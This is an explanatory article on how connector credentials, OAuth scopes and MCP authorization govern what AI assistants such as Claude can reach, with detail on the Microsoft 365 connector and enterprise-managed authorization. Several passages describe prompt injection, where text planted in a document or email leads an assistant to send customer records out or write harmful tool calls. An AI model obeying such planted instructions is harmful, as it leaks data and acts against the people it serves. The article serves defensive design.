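# Connector credentials and what AI assistants can reach in test and production environments

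## How a connector credential gives an AI assistant its access

On its own, an AI assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT works from what its model learned in training and the text its user types. A *connector* is software that lets the assistant read from, or act in, another system, such as an employee's mailbox, a file store, a code repository, or a customer database. These systems refuse requests from unknown programs, so the connector presents a *connector credential*, a token or key that shows what it is allowed to do. That credential largely determines what the assistant can read and change.

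Many connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. The host is the application that the employee uses. A client inside the host handles the connection to an MCP server, which offers tools, such as one that searches mail.

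### From a question to the data

Suppose an employee asks a connected assistant when a supplier in Lisbon promised to deliver.

1. The host passes the question to the model, along with a list of the tools that the connectors offer. The model has no line to the mailbox and can only write text. Here it writes a *tool call*, a short structured request that names a tool (search mail) and its inputs ("Lisbon", "delivery").
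2. The client turns the tool call into a web request to the MCP server and attaches an *access token*, a short-lived credential. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the part of the standard that deals with access, requires the token on every request.
3. The MCP server checks that the token is still valid and that it is meant for this server and no other. An expired token gets a refusal with the error code 401. A valid token without the necessary permission gets a 403, ideally with the name of the missing permission, so that the client can go back and ask the user for it.
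4. The MCP server contacts the mail service. For this it needs a second token, from the mail service's own sign-in system. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server to pass on the token that it received from the client.
5. The mail service checks the second token, looks up which account it stands for, and returns matching messages that this account may read.
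6. The host places the messages in the model's *context*, the text from which the model writes its next output, and the model answers with the date.

Both permission checks depend on a token, not on the wording of the question or any instruction the developers gave the model, such as "use only test data". Once the messages are in the model's context, the mail service no longer controls them, and the model can repeat them in its answer or include them in its next tool call.

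This matters because strangers write much of what a mailbox contains. *Prompt injection* is text that somebody plants in a document, message or web page and that an AI system follows as if it were an instruction. *Delegated access for AI agents* (2026), an article from WorkOS, a company that sells sign-in software, gives the example of a document containing an order to retrieve all customer records and send them to an outside address. An assistant that can reach the records and send data out may well comply.

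Two design practices reduce the harm. *Least privilege* means granting only the access a task needs, so that an assistant meant to read mail cannot send it. *Credential isolation* means keeping credentials where neither the model nor an unrelated system can read or reuse them. In the Lisbon example, the client attaches the token after the model has written its tool call, so a planted message cannot get the model to reveal the token. The message can still get the model to write a harmful tool call, and the client will attach a valid token to it.

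### Consent, scopes and two kinds of token

Such tokens usually come from OAuth, the common standard that lets a person or administrator give one application access to another without sharing a password. Before OAuth, people shared their passwords with applications, and *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems this caused. The outside application had to store the password and gained more access than it needed. The user could shut out one application only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too.

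Under OAuth, an employee who connects a mailbox signs in on the mail provider's own page, so the application never handles the password. The page lists what the application wants, and the employee agrees or declines, a step called *consent*. Some employers make this decision themselves and have their identity provider, the system through which staff sign in, issue the tokens. Each permission the application asks for is a *scope*, and it stays attached to the token. In an example from Microsoft's developer guide, an application asks for one scope to read the user's calendar and another to send mail as the user. After consent, the provider's authorization server, which issues the tokens, gives the application a one-time code to exchange for them.

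An application's access depends on its scopes and on whether it acts for a user or in its own name. With *delegated access*, it acts for a signed-in user, and its *effective access* is limited to what both the token's scopes and the user's own rights allow (engineers sometimes call this the intersection rule). With *application access*, it acts in its own name, and no user's rights limit it. The two are easy to confuse because their permissions can have identical names. Microsoft's example is Files.Read.All. As a delegated permission, it lets an application read the files that the signed-in user can open. As an application permission, it lets the application read every file in the *tenant*, the organisation's separate area within Microsoft's cloud. Only an administrator can consent to the application version.

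A user's access token lasts one hour, according to Google Cloud's *Token types*. The authorization server can also issue a *refresh token*, which the application stores and trades for new access tokens without asking the user to sign in again. On Microsoft's consent page, this appears as "Maintain access to data you have given it access to". In Microsoft's system, a refresh token lasts 90 days by default and each use yields a new one, so a connector in regular use can keep its access more or less indefinitely. If the application runs on a server that can keep a secret, its refresh token still works after the user changes their password, so the user or an administrator has to revoke the token itself to end the access.

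### Three kinds of credential

Some connectors have no consent page and instead use a *service account* or an *API key*. A service account belongs to a program and often serves everyone who uses that program. An API key is a fixed string that a developer copies into the program's settings, and it typically works until somebody revokes it.

| Credential | Whose rights apply | Who appears in the logs | What a thief gains |
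|---|---|---|---|
| Per-user delegated token | The user's, within the token's scopes | The user | One person's data, for about an hour with an access token, or for months with a refresh token and the application's own credentials |
| Shared service account | The account's own, whoever asks | The service account | Everything the account can reach, which may include every user's data |
| Long-lived API key | Whatever the issuing company attached to the key | The key or its project, and often no person | Everything the key opens, until somebody notices and revokes it |

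WorkOS describes a payroll assistant that runs under a shared service account with access to all salary records. It correctly answers employees' questions about their own pay, but a question about a colleague's pay, worded the right way, can also get a correct answer because both requests reach the payroll system under the same account. Any limit on whose pay an employee can see has to come from the assistant's own code or instructions, and a model can misread instructions.

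Shared accounts also make logs harder to interpret. Google Cloud warns that its audit logs record the service account but not the application using it, so if several applications share an account, an investigator may not be able to tell which one acted. Such accounts tend to gain access as developers add features, and because they belong to no employee, they aren't closed when someone leaves the company. Short-lived credentials make activity somewhat easier to trace. When a person or program uses them to act as a service account, most Google Cloud services log both identities. Some newer tokens also identify both the user and the AI agent.

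An API key may not identify who is using it. Google's *Manage API keys* explains that a standard key ties a request to a project for billing and quotas but does not identify an account, so Google's permission system has no account whose rights it can check. Keys from other companies may stand for an account and carry all of its rights, which makes losing one more harmful. Companies still use API keys because they are quick to set up. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure of 45.6% for organisations that run their AI agents on shared API keys.

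Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet, of which 30.45% used OAuth and 29% a fixed token or API key. The remaining 40.55% required no credential, which the standard allows because it makes authorization optional. The researchers counted only servers that security search engines can find, so their figures are a poor guide to connectors inside company networks. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one gave access to a company's customer database. Its owners had intended it for internal use and had forgotten to require a credential, so anyone who could connect to it could query over 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

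### Test, staging and production

"Internal" described what those owners had in mind. "Test" and "staging" often work in the same way.

The *production environment* is the live system, with real users and real data. A *test environment* is a separate copy where developers try out changes, and *staging* is the last copy before release, as close to production as the company can manage. Companies keep them apart because unfinished code goes wrong, and in staging a faulty command should destroy only data that nobody needs. The drawback is that companies usually secure staging less strictly. More people can log in, the logs record more detail, and fewer alarms go off.

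Keeping staging and production apart requires separate servers, databases and credentials. A company can copy its own application and database fairly easily, but it seldom has a second copy of its mail service, because it rents that service from Microsoft or Google and keeps all its employees' mailboxes there. So a connector in staging reaches production data as soon as somebody connects it to an ordinary work account.

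Google's sign-in system has a status called "Testing" for applications, but an application with this status can still be connected to real accounts and real data. According to Google's *Manage App Audience*, it can have at most 100 listed test users, whose authorisations expire after seven days. Google warns each tester about the risks of giving an unverified application access to their data. If a company's administrator marks the application as "Trusted", Google removes both limits for that company's users. The administrator can instead block the application.

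### Ana's test assistant

In a hypothetical example, an engineer named Ana is building an assistant to sort her company's customer complaints. Her first version runs on a staging server, with a staging database and a web address containing "staging". To give the assistant mail to sort, Ana presses "connect mailbox", signs in with her work account, and allows the application to read her mail and keep that access. The staging server stores the refresh token.

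Ana asks the test assistant for this week's complaints. The staging server sends the mail service a request with an access token. The mail service confirms that the token is valid, includes the scope for reading mail, and is tied to Ana's account. It then returns messages from Ana's real mailbox, which may include a contract draft or a letter from the personnel department if they match the search terms. The test assistant has read production email, and every check worked as designed. An administrator could have blocked the application, because the token identifies it. Without such a rule, calling the server "staging" doesn't limit what the assistant can read.

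The staging logs may now contain parts of those messages, which any colleague with a staging login can read. Anyone can email Ana, so someone can plant an instruction in a message that reaches the unfinished assistant. If she had also consented to a scope for sending mail, a bug could make the assistant email real customers in her name.

A thief who breaks into the staging server, which is probably less well guarded, also finds her tokens there. Access tokens of this kind are *bearer tokens*, which work for whoever holds them. A copied one works for up to an hour. The thief also needs the application's credentials to use the refresh token, but those are probably on the same server.

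Ana now revokes the token and connects a *synthetic account*, which belongs to an invented person. A colleague has filled it with two hundred invented complaints. The server, code and scopes stay the same. The mail service runs the same checks, but the new token is for the synthetic account, so it returns the invented messages. The thief can get these too, but they contain no real person's complaints.

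If the synthetic account is in the company's ordinary tenant, it may have the rights of any new employee, including access to shared folders and the staff directory, and a token with broad enough scopes would let the assistant reach those too. A separate test tenant avoids this. The account limits the assistant's reach only if the access is delegated. If Ana gave the assistant an application permission for mail in the ordinary tenant, the assistant could read every mailbox that the permission covers.

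Suppose instead that Ana keeps her real mailbox connected, and a network administrator blocks traffic from the staging server to the mail service. Her token is still valid. The assistant writes the same tool call and the server attaches the same token, but the request never reaches the mail service. Ana gets a connection error, and no email enters the model's context.

If the synthetic account is with the same mail provider as Ana's, its mail probably comes from the same network address, so the rule would block both. The company would then need a stand-in mail service inside staging, or a filter that lets through only the test tenant. The rule also covers only traffic that leaves the staging server. If Ana's connector goes through an MCP server that another company hosts, the staging server contacts the MCP server, which calls the mail service from its own network with its own token. The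 rule doesn't block that call.

A thief who copies the token can also use it from a different machine. By default, Google Cloud doesn't tie a user's access token to a particular network. Companies can turn on certificate-based access, which makes the token work only with a valid digital certificate.

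## The Microsoft 365 connector for Claude and the limits of user-level access

Many companies keep their mail, documents and chat in Microsoft 365, so a connector to it can reach most of what an office worker reads and writes. Anthropic hosts one for Claude that covers Outlook (mail and calendars), SharePoint (team sites with document libraries), OneDrive (each employee's own file store) and Teams (chats and channels). Access is delegated, as it was for Ana's test assistant, so Claude acts for the employee who connected it. Anthropic doesn't support a version that signs in under its own account.

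The Microsoft 365 connector generally lets Claude reach whatever the employee using it can reach. But many employees have access to far more than anyone intended, and some hold administrator roles that give them even more.

### Two consents and two tokens

Before anyone can connect on the Team and Enterprise plans, which Anthropic sells to organisations, an owner of the company's Claude account must switch the connector on. A Global Administrator, who holds the most powerful role in Microsoft's identity provider, Entra, must then approve its permissions for the whole tenant. Employees who connect later only have to sign in. According to Anthropic's *Set up the Microsoft 365 connector*, they see no consent page, so most of them never read the permissions that give the connector access to their mailbox.

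The owner's decision applies only inside the company's Claude account. An employee with an individual Claude plan can connect a work mailbox once the Microsoft administrator has consented, unless the company turns on a setting that confines work accounts to its own Claude organisation.

The administrator's consent adds two applications to the tenant, a client and a server. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Using the Microsoft 365 Connector for Claude*, a review from April 2026, the client holds only a permission to call the server on the user's behalf. The server holds the permissions for mail, files and chats. A request passes through both:

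1. The employee presses "Connect" and signs in on Microsoft's page. Entra issues an access token that works only at the connector's MCP server, along with a refresh token.
2. When the model writes a tool call, Claude's servers send it to the MCP server with that access token.
3. The MCP server presents the token to Entra together with its own credentials. It asks for a new token for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365.
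4. Entra issues the Graph token in the employee's name, with the delegated scopes that the administrator approved.
5. The MCP server sends the search to Graph, which checks the employee's rights and returns the results.

This is the *on-behalf-of* exchange, one way for an MCP server to get the second token that the protocol requires. Microsoft designed it to pass the user's identity and permissions through a chain of programs. It can pass only delegated scopes, so the server can't add rights of its own.

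Neither the employee nor the Claude client ever holds the Graph token. A thief who copied the first token could presumably call the connector's tools until it expired, but couldn't use it to download the mailbox directly from Graph.

Anthropic's servers store the access and refresh tokens in encrypted form, so a company that uses the connector relies on Anthropic to protect a working credential for every connected employee. Companies that run the Claude desktop application on models from another provider have two alternatives. In the first, the refresh token stays on the employee's device, and Anthropic keeps no token after a request ends. In the second, the connector runs entirely on the device, and neither tokens nor Microsoft 365 data pass through Anthropic.

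An access token typically lasts 60 to 90 minutes, and Anthropic's servers renew it without asking the employee. The refresh token expires after 90 days without use, Microsoft's usual limit. On January 30, 2021, Microsoft withdrew the option to change this limit with a token lifetime policy in Entra, and it ignores old policies that still do so. Anthropic's advice that administrators can use such a policy therefore seems out of date. Microsoft instead recommends a rule that makes people sign in again at set intervals, but this works badly with the connector because its later requests come from Anthropic's servers, not the employee.

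To cut off access sooner, the employee can disconnect in Claude, or an administrator can revoke the employee's tokens in Entra. An access token already in use may still work until it expires. Microsoft's Continuous Access Evaluation feature cancels such tokens almost immediately after events such as an account being disabled, but only if both the application and the service support it.

### The intersection rule

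In Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy*, two overlapping circles illustrate the intersection rule, one for what the application may do and the other for what the user may do. A request succeeds only in the overlap:

effective access = (what the scopes allow) ∩ (what the user may do)

An administrator's consent changes only the connector's permissions. It doesn't give employees access to new files, and a promotion that gives an employee access to new files doesn't add a scope to the connector.

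With the delegated version of Files.Read.All, an application can read only what its user can open. In Microsoft's example of a user named Tom, this covers files he owns, files colleagues shared with him directly or through a group, and files he can open because of a role. Roles can let the same connector reach more for an administrator than for other staff.

Suppose Ben works in sales and Carla is a SharePoint administrator at the same company. Both connect Claude with identical scopes, and both ask how many jobs next year's budget would cut. The answer is in a spreadsheet on the finance team's site. Ben can't open that site, so his search finds nothing.

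Carla's result depends on whether she has given herself access to the finance site. Microsoft states that SharePoint and Global Administrators don't automatically have access to every site or every user's OneDrive, but can give themselves access to any of them. If Carla has never done so for the finance site, she gets the same empty result as Ben. If she made herself an administrator of that site last spring to repair a broken page and forgot to remove herself, Claude finds the spreadsheet and gives her the number.

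Claude couldn't take over the site for Carla. She has the right to do it, but the connector requests no scope for managing sites or their administrators.

Microsoft treats private OneDrive files more strictly. According to Microsoft, its search leaves out files in someone else's OneDrive if the searcher can open them only as an added administrator of that OneDrive, so Claude's search should miss them too. But the connector also has a tool that opens a file by its address, and an added administrator has full access to the contents. Carla could probably still get Claude to read a private file if she knew its address.

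Mailboxes follow different rules because Microsoft controls access to mail and calendars through a separate set of roles in Exchange Online, its mail system. According to ad-cloud-sec's *Privileged Accounts and the Claude M365 Connector*, the Exchange Administrator role lets someone manage mailboxes but not read their contents, and even a Global Administrator who connects Claude gets only their own mail unless somebody has granted them access to a particular mailbox.

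Claude does follow such grants, through a scope called Mail.Read.Shared, so an executive assistant who can open a director's inbox in Outlook can also search it with Claude. In SharePoint, by contrast, anyone who administers a site can open everything on it, and a company can make one group of people administrators of every site.

### The April 2026 dispute about administrators

The researcher reported the administrator problem to Anthropic on April 8, 2026, by email and through Anthropic's vulnerability reporting programme. The complaint was about the security guide's assurance that users cannot access other users' private files or emails. ad-cloud-sec argued that this is untrue for people with certain administrator roles, because SharePoint applies an administrator's power to override site permissions to any request made in that administrator's name. The same scopes that give Ben access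 to a few sites would then give Carla access to nearly the whole tenant.

According to the researcher's paraphrase, Anthropic replied that an account with such a role already has access to other users' data under Microsoft's permission model. A connector with the same access is using delegated permissions as intended.

| Scope | Ordinary employee | SharePoint administrator, according to ad-cloud-sec | SharePoint administrator, according to Microsoft |
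|---|---|---|---|
| Sites.Read.All | Sites the employee can open | Every site in the tenant | Sites the administrator can open, including any they have given themselves |
| Files.Read.All | Own files and files that others shared | Every file in the tenant | Own and shared files, and files in any site or OneDrive they have given themselves |

Anthropic is right about how the connector works, and the researcher concedes this. In Microsoft's example, the files Tom can already access include those he can open through a role. The researcher claims more about SharePoint than Microsoft's documentation supports. The post doesn't describe a test in which an administrator used Claude to search a site they had never given themselves access to, and Microsoft's statement suggests such a search would find nothing.

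The criticism of the wording still holds after this correction. Carla can read a colleague's private files once she adds herself to their OneDrive, and a manager who takes over the OneDrive of someone who has left can read that person's files. Anthropic's guide also describes searching shared mailboxes, which can contain other people's mail. The disputed sentence is still in the current guide, a few lines below the accurate statement that users can reach only data they already have permission for. A company deciding who may connect could easily read the disputed sentence as a promise that covers administrators. Anthropic could fix it with a short qualification.

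The researcher also argued that chat makes it easier for administrators to read colleagues' files. Doing so used to require an admin portal, a command or a formal search procedure, and most administrators never went to the trouble. Typing a question into a chat takes seconds and, the researcher added, leaves fewer clues in the logs about the administrator's purpose.

If Microsoft's description is correct, Carla still has to do some of the old work, because she must deliberately give herself access to a site before Claude can search it. She can skip that step for sites where she already has standing access. Microsoft describes customers who add a group of privileged administrators to every site, a practice it advises against. In such a company, ad-cloud-sec's description of a tenant-wide search is nearly accurate, except for private OneDrive files. Whether Microsoft or ad-cloud-sec is right,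 administrators would do better to connect Claude from an ordinary account without those roles.

### Old sharing mistakes and AI search

Ordinary employees accumulate access too. Someone opens a project site to the whole company and forgets about it, or a group keeps its access to a library long after its members have changed jobs. As ad-cloud-sec points out, most of this access does no harm while nobody knows the files exist. A search across everything an employee can open will find those files.

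Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* gives the example of an invented company, Contoso Electronics, that has a site with sensitive budget information. Few people know about the site, so its owner never set proper permissions. When Alex, a marketing specialist, asks Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, about budgets, it answers from that site because Alex's existing permissions allow access. Claude would presumably give the same kind of answer through the connector.

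Anthropic doesn't support the Microsoft permissions that give an application access only to chosen sites, which have names ending in "Selected". The connector depends on a SharePoint search that covers the whole tenant and needs the scope Sites.Read.All. An administrator can revoke that scope, but the connector then loses SharePoint altogether. Anthropic's *Connect to Microsoft 365* suggests that employees name a site in their question, such as the engineering team's. This may improve the results, but it is only an instruction to the model, and the token still gives access to the other sites.

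Companies can instead change what the search returns. Office 365 for IT Pros had applied Restricted Content Discovery, a per-site setting that Microsoft built to keep content away from Copilot, to the site that holds the draft chapters of its book. When its reviewer asked Claude about the book, Claude listed files from other sites but none from that one. This was a single informal test, but the result makes sense because the setting removes a site's documents from the search results that Claude receives.

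Restricted SharePoint Search limits company-wide search to up to 100 sites that an administrator approves, plus files that the employee already uses or that colleagues have shared directly. This makes search worse for everyone, including people who never use AI. Microsoft designed the restriction for Copilot, so ad-cloud-sec advises companies to check that it works with Claude before they rely on it. Owners on the Enterprise plan can also block files and emails that carry chosen sensitivity labels, but this feature is still in beta.

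These measures hide files without correcting who can open them. The researcher therefore recommends reviewing SharePoint permissions before the connector goes live, because files exposed by old permission mistakes become searchable on the first day.

Sharing a chat can also reveal information to people who don't have access to the source documents. Colleagues can't see the documents that the connector retrieved, but they can see Claude's answer, including anything it repeats from those documents.

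### Conditional Access

Many companies also restrict how employees sign in. Microsoft's system for this is *Conditional Access*, a set of rules in Entra such as "only from a company laptop" or "only from the office network". The employee signs in once, from their own device, and after that Claude's servers request tokens from Entra. In Anthropic's tests, Entra treated these later requests as coming from Anthropic's network addresses. The requests identified the employee and included a record of the device used to connect.

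| Rule | Effect on the connector |
|---|---|
| Only members of certain groups | Works |
| Multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code) | Works when the employee connects |
| Only devices that meet company standards | Works, but Entra checks the device recorded at connection |
| Only from certain networks or places | Blocks the connector for everyone |
| Sign in again at set intervals | Interrupts the connector and forces employees to reconnect |

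The device rule doesn't stop an employee from connecting on a company laptop and then using Claude on a personal phone, because the phone app uses the same connection and Entra keeps checking the laptop's record. If an employee connects from a device that doesn't qualify, they get through the connection screen, but tool calls fail until they reconnect from one that does.

A location rule fails because the request comes from Anthropic's addresses, whether the employee is in the office or in a hotel. Anthropic suggests exempting its address ranges from the rule, which restores the connector but exempts all employees' connector activity, wherever they are. Exempting the same addresses from a sign-in interval rule ends the periodic reconnections, and the connection then lasts until it has gone unused for 90 days. A company that wants shorter connections can leave the interval rule in place and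 accept the interruptions.

Anthropic warns against accommodating employees whose devices fail the check by relaxing the rule to accept either an approved device or multi-factor authentication. The proof of multi-factor authentication also stays with the connection, so every employee could pass and the rule would no longer reliably enforce the device requirement.

The version that runs entirely on the employee's device largely avoids these problems. Its requests go straight from the device to Microsoft, so Microsoft should be able to check location rules against the employee's real network. If the employee signs in through the operating system's account service, the tokens also identify the device.

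### Write tools and approval

The connector could only read data when Office 365 for IT Pros reviewed it in April 2026. Anthropic now lists 35 write tools, which let Claude send mail, create inbox rules, change calendar events, replace or delete files, and post in Teams. Anthropic added the Teams tools in September 2026. The intersection rule covers these actions too, so Claude can change only files that the employee can edit. If Carla is still an administrator of the finance site, Claude could overwrite its spreadsheet in her name.

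The connector has some built-in limits. Claude can't send attachments, deleted files go to the recycle bin, and each user has a cap on writes, sends and recipients. Emails are the only things Claude writes that carry a label identifying them as an AI agent's work.

Two controls determine whether a write tool works. On Microsoft's side, the administrator must have approved the matching scope, such as Mail.Send. On Anthropic's side, an administrator of the company's Claude account sets each tool to Blocked, Needs approval or Always allow. Under Needs approval, Claude asks the employee to confirm each use. If an instruction planted in an email leads the model to write a harmful tool call, this confirmation is often the only point at which a person could notice.

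Anthropic has been loosening this check. In an earlier edition of its guide, Anthropic ruled out Always allow for eight tools that send messages or create or change calendar events. The current list has eleven, and the additions cover deleting events, replying to invitations and automatic replies. But since November 9, 2026, administrators have been able to set these tools to Always allow, and each employee can then choose to skip the confirmations. Companies that first added the connector after that date don't have the restriction.

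On or after December 9, 2026, Anthropic plans to end it for the remaining companies, except those that have enabled its settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Any of the eleven tools that an administrator hasn't set will then change to Needs approval.

The same date matters for companies that used the connector before the write tools existed. Anthropic blocked some write tools for them by default, and it will switch these to Needs approval unless an administrator has set them to Blocked or has blocked the whole connector. An administrator who does nothing will therefore end up with tools turned on. (Anthropic's guides disagree about the weeks in between. The security guide has the restriction ending as soon as an administrator chooses Always allow, while one passage in the set-up guide has employees confirming each use until December.)

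Permissions on Microsoft's side can still keep Claude from writing. According to Anthropic, if an administrator approved the connector before Anthropic added the write scopes, the tenant stays read-only until somebody approves them. An administrator can do so by accident. Some Teams tools fail with a "Missing scope" error in tenants with an old consent, and the administrator fixes this by consenting again, which approves all the scopes the connector currently lists, including the write scopes. An administrator who wants the connector to stay read-only must then revoke the write scopes one by one.

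Claude may use a tool set to "Always allow" without asking even when nobody is watching, both in some scheduled tasks and in a mode called "Automatically approve". In that mode, Claude can also use tools without this setting unless an automated check flags the action or the company requires approval. Anthropic acknowledges that the check can miss risky actions.

The eleven tools mostly affect other people's inboxes, chats and calendars. They do not include tools for replacing a document, deleting a folder or creating an inbox rule, so the special restriction never covered those actions.

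### Pilot groups

A company can limit the connector to a small group at first. In Entra, an administrator sets "Assignment required" to "Yes" on both of the connector's applications and assigns the same people to each, so nobody else can connect. An administrator can also grant write scopes to some users and leave the rest of the group with read-only access, but must do this one user at a time because these grants can't cover a group.

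*Securing the Claude Enterprise M365 Connector*, an earlier review by ad-cloud-sec based on an assessment at a large company, calls the choice of this group the primary control over risk. It also reports that the setting doesn't cancel tokens Entra has already issued, so an employee who connected the week before keeps a valid refresh token until an administrator revokes it.

A pilot limits how many people connect, but each of them uses a real account, so even their first question reaches production mail and files, as Ana's did when she connected her own mailbox. One executive assistant with access to the directors' inboxes could expose more data than fifty salespeople could. The researcher would keep such executive assistants out of the early group unless they pass a separate security review, along with anyone who holds a Global, Exchange, SharePoint or Security Administrator role. Anthropic's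 example of a pilot group is "IT Security Test Group", whose members are among the people in a company most likely to hold those roles.

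## Enterprise-managed authorization and the employer's control over tokens

An administrator can approve, limit and cut off the Microsoft 365 connector in Entra because Microsoft runs both the company's sign-in system and its mail. Most other tools lack this arrangement. Jira, Figma and Notion, for example, each have their own authorization server. When an employee connects Claude to Jira in the ordinary way, Jira's maker, Atlassian, gives Claude a token directly. The company's identity provider may have handled the employee's sign-in, but it doesn't see the link between the two applications, as Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell note in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (2026), a draft internet standard.

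With ten such services and 500 employees, there can be 5,000 of these links. According to Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, new employees have to connect each service by hand, the security team can't apply one rule to everyone, and an administrator has to revoke access service by service when somebody leaves. Some teams fell back on worse credentials. Bil Harmer, the security chief at the database company Supabase, says in Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* that people had to be organisation owners to use Supabase through Claude, or their company had to give the whole team personal access tokens.

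Aaron Parecki, who works on identity standards at Okta, proposed a remedy in June 2025 in *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows*. Model Context Protocol declared the resulting extension stable on June 18, 2026. It lets the employer's identity provider decide which employees can use which MCP servers. The underlying pattern, in which one application reaches another through an identity provider that both already trust, is called *Cross App Access*. It relies on the *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, or *ID-JAG*, a short-lived signed token in which the identity provider vouches for one employee, to one service, for the use of one application. (JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a common format for signed tokens.)

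### From sign-in to tool call

Suppose Ben, the salesman from the earlier example, opens Claude for the first time and asks which of his Jira tasks are overdue. His company uses Okta, and an administrator has turned on the Jira connector for the sales team.

1. Ben signs in to Claude on Okta's page. Okta checks his password and, if the company requires it, a second proof of identity. It then gives Claude an *ID token*, a signed record of who signed in, with Claude as its recipient.
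2. Claude sends the ID token back to Okta and asks for an ID-JAG for Atlassian, listing the scopes it wants. Okta checks Claude's own credentials and confirms that it issued the ID token to this same application.
3. Okta applies the administrator's policy, which can depend on Ben's groups, his role and the company's sign-in conditions. The policy determines whether Claude may act for Ben at Atlassian and with which scopes, and Okta can grant fewer than Claude requested. If the policy forbids the connection, Claude gets an error and no ID-JAG.
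4. Otherwise Okta signs an ID-JAG and sends it to Claude. It contains Ben's identifier, the addresses of Okta and of Atlassian's authorization server, Claude's client ID, a serial number and an expiry time, and usually the scopes. In the draft standard's example, it lasts 300 seconds.
5. Claude sends the ID-JAG to Atlassian's authorization server, which validates it, finds Ben's Atlassian account and applies Atlassian's own rules. These can narrow the scopes again or block the request. If nothing fails, Atlassian issues an access token.
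6. Claude calls Atlassian's MCP server with the access token. The server makes the usual checks of validity, recipient and scope, then returns the tasks that Ben may see.

Ben never sees a consent page for Jira, and Okta never issues a token that grants access to it. Atlassian insisted on issuing the access token itself because it didn't want its products to trust outside tokens directly. It validates the ID-JAG once, centrally, before issuing the token.

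Much of the security rests on step 5. Anthropic gives developers of connectors an ordered list of checks for it.

| What the service's authorization server checks | What the check keeps out |
|---|---|
| The issuer is exactly the one that this customer registered | Another company's identity provider |
| The signature matches the issuer's published keys | Forged tokens |
| The token is of the ID-JAG type | Other signed tokens, such as an ID token |
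| The recipient is this authorization server | An ID-JAG meant for a different service |
| The client ID matches the application making the request | An ID-JAG that another application has copied |
| The token identifies a user and hasn't expired | Incomplete or old tokens |
| Nobody has used this serial number before | A second use of the same ID-JAG |

The first check has to cover the whole address. Anthropic can issue these tokens itself for some customers, and the addresses identifying those customers differ only in the last part. A service that compared only the beginning would let one customer's users into another customer's data.

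Email addresses need similar care, because whoever runs an identity provider can put any address in the tokens it signs. An attacker could open a workspace (a customer's separate area) at the same service, register an identity provider there and use it to sign a token containing Ben's address. Anthropic therefore tells services to look for the user only within the workspace that trusts the issuer, to accept an email address only if the service has verified it or the workspace has verified the address's domain, and to issue a token for that workspace alone.

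Ben's scopes can pass through three filters: the list that an administrator chooses in Claude, the policy at the identity provider, and the service's own rules. His rights in Jira apply after that, so Claude still can't reach a project that he can't open. A filter can also allow every scope. In its guide for early adopters, Okta told administrators to select "Allow all" as the scope condition for each service, which left any narrowing to Claude's settings and the service.

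### How quickly the employer can end access

In the ordinary flow, Claude may hold a refresh token for every connected service, each valid for months. In the enterprise-managed flow, Claude doesn't use refresh tokens from the services, and Anthropic asks services not to issue them. When an access token expires, Claude gets a new ID-JAG and exchanges it for another access token, without interrupting the employee. The identity provider can apply its policy each time, so removing Ben from the sales group can stop Claude from getting the next token.

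Revocation at the identity provider immediately stops only new tokens, although Model Context Protocol's guide describes it as taking effect immediately across all clients. As with the Microsoft 365 connector, a departed employee can keep access until the current access token expires. That takes at most an hour with a one-hour token, but the access token in the draft standard's example lasts 24 hours. Anthropic suggests that companies shorten these lifetimes, since renewal no longer requires any effort from employees.

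A long-lived credential still exists, though. Anthropic's developer guide *Enterprise Managed Auth for connectors* (July 2026 text) describes a refresh token from the identity provider, which Claude uses to request each new assertion. A thief could not use this token without Claude's own credentials, but with both could probably get access to every service approved for the employee. Having a single credential to revoke is useful to the employer, but it also makes that credential more valuable to steal.

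Anthropic has since added a variant, still in beta, in which Claude signs the token in place of the identity provider. The token contains the employee's email address and Anthropic's assurance that they are a current member of the company's Claude organisation, but no groups. This suits companies without a supported identity provider. It removes the policy check in step 3, so the employer must control access through Claude's settings. The service must also rely on Anthropic to identify the employee.

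### Audience binding

Each credential in Ben's example has one intended recipient, called its *audience*. The ID token is for Claude, the ID-JAG is for Atlassian's authorization server, and the access token is for Atlassian's MCP server. *Audience binding* means that a token is valid only for its audience. Someone who copies Ben's Atlassian token can read Jira as Ben until the token expires, but can't use it to open his Figma files.

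For this to work, the client must specify which service it wants a token for, the authorization server must record that in the token, and the service must check it. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* traces the first requirement to the June 2025 revision of the protocol. Some authorization servers don't support the second, in which case the MCP server has to verify in another way that the token was meant for it.

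The ban on passing tokens along follows from the same idea. Imagine a company that builds an MCP server to search its internal wiki. Claude sends this server a token, and the wiki happens to accept any token from the company's authorization server. The least work for the developer is to forward Claude's token to the wiki and return whatever comes back. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls this *token passthrough* and forbids it for several reasons:

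- Any program that holds the token can skip the MCP server and call the wiki directly, which avoids whatever limits and monitoring the server applies.
- The wiki's logs may show the request under a different identity from that of the MCP server that forwarded it, so an investigator can't easily tell what happened.
- If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can collect the tokens that arrive there and use them at all the others.

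The developer should instead have the MCP server obtain a separate token for the wiki, for example through an on-behalf-of exchange like the one in the Microsoft 365 connector. An attacker who breaks into the MCP server may still find both tokens there, so the rule limits the damage from a stolen token but doesn't protect the server itself.

### The July 2026 revision

Model Context Protocol published a new revision of its standard on July 28, 2026. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) counts six refinements to authorization and notes that all of them apply long-established OAuth practice. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the details. The most important ones concern clients that, like Claude, deal with many authorization servers at once.

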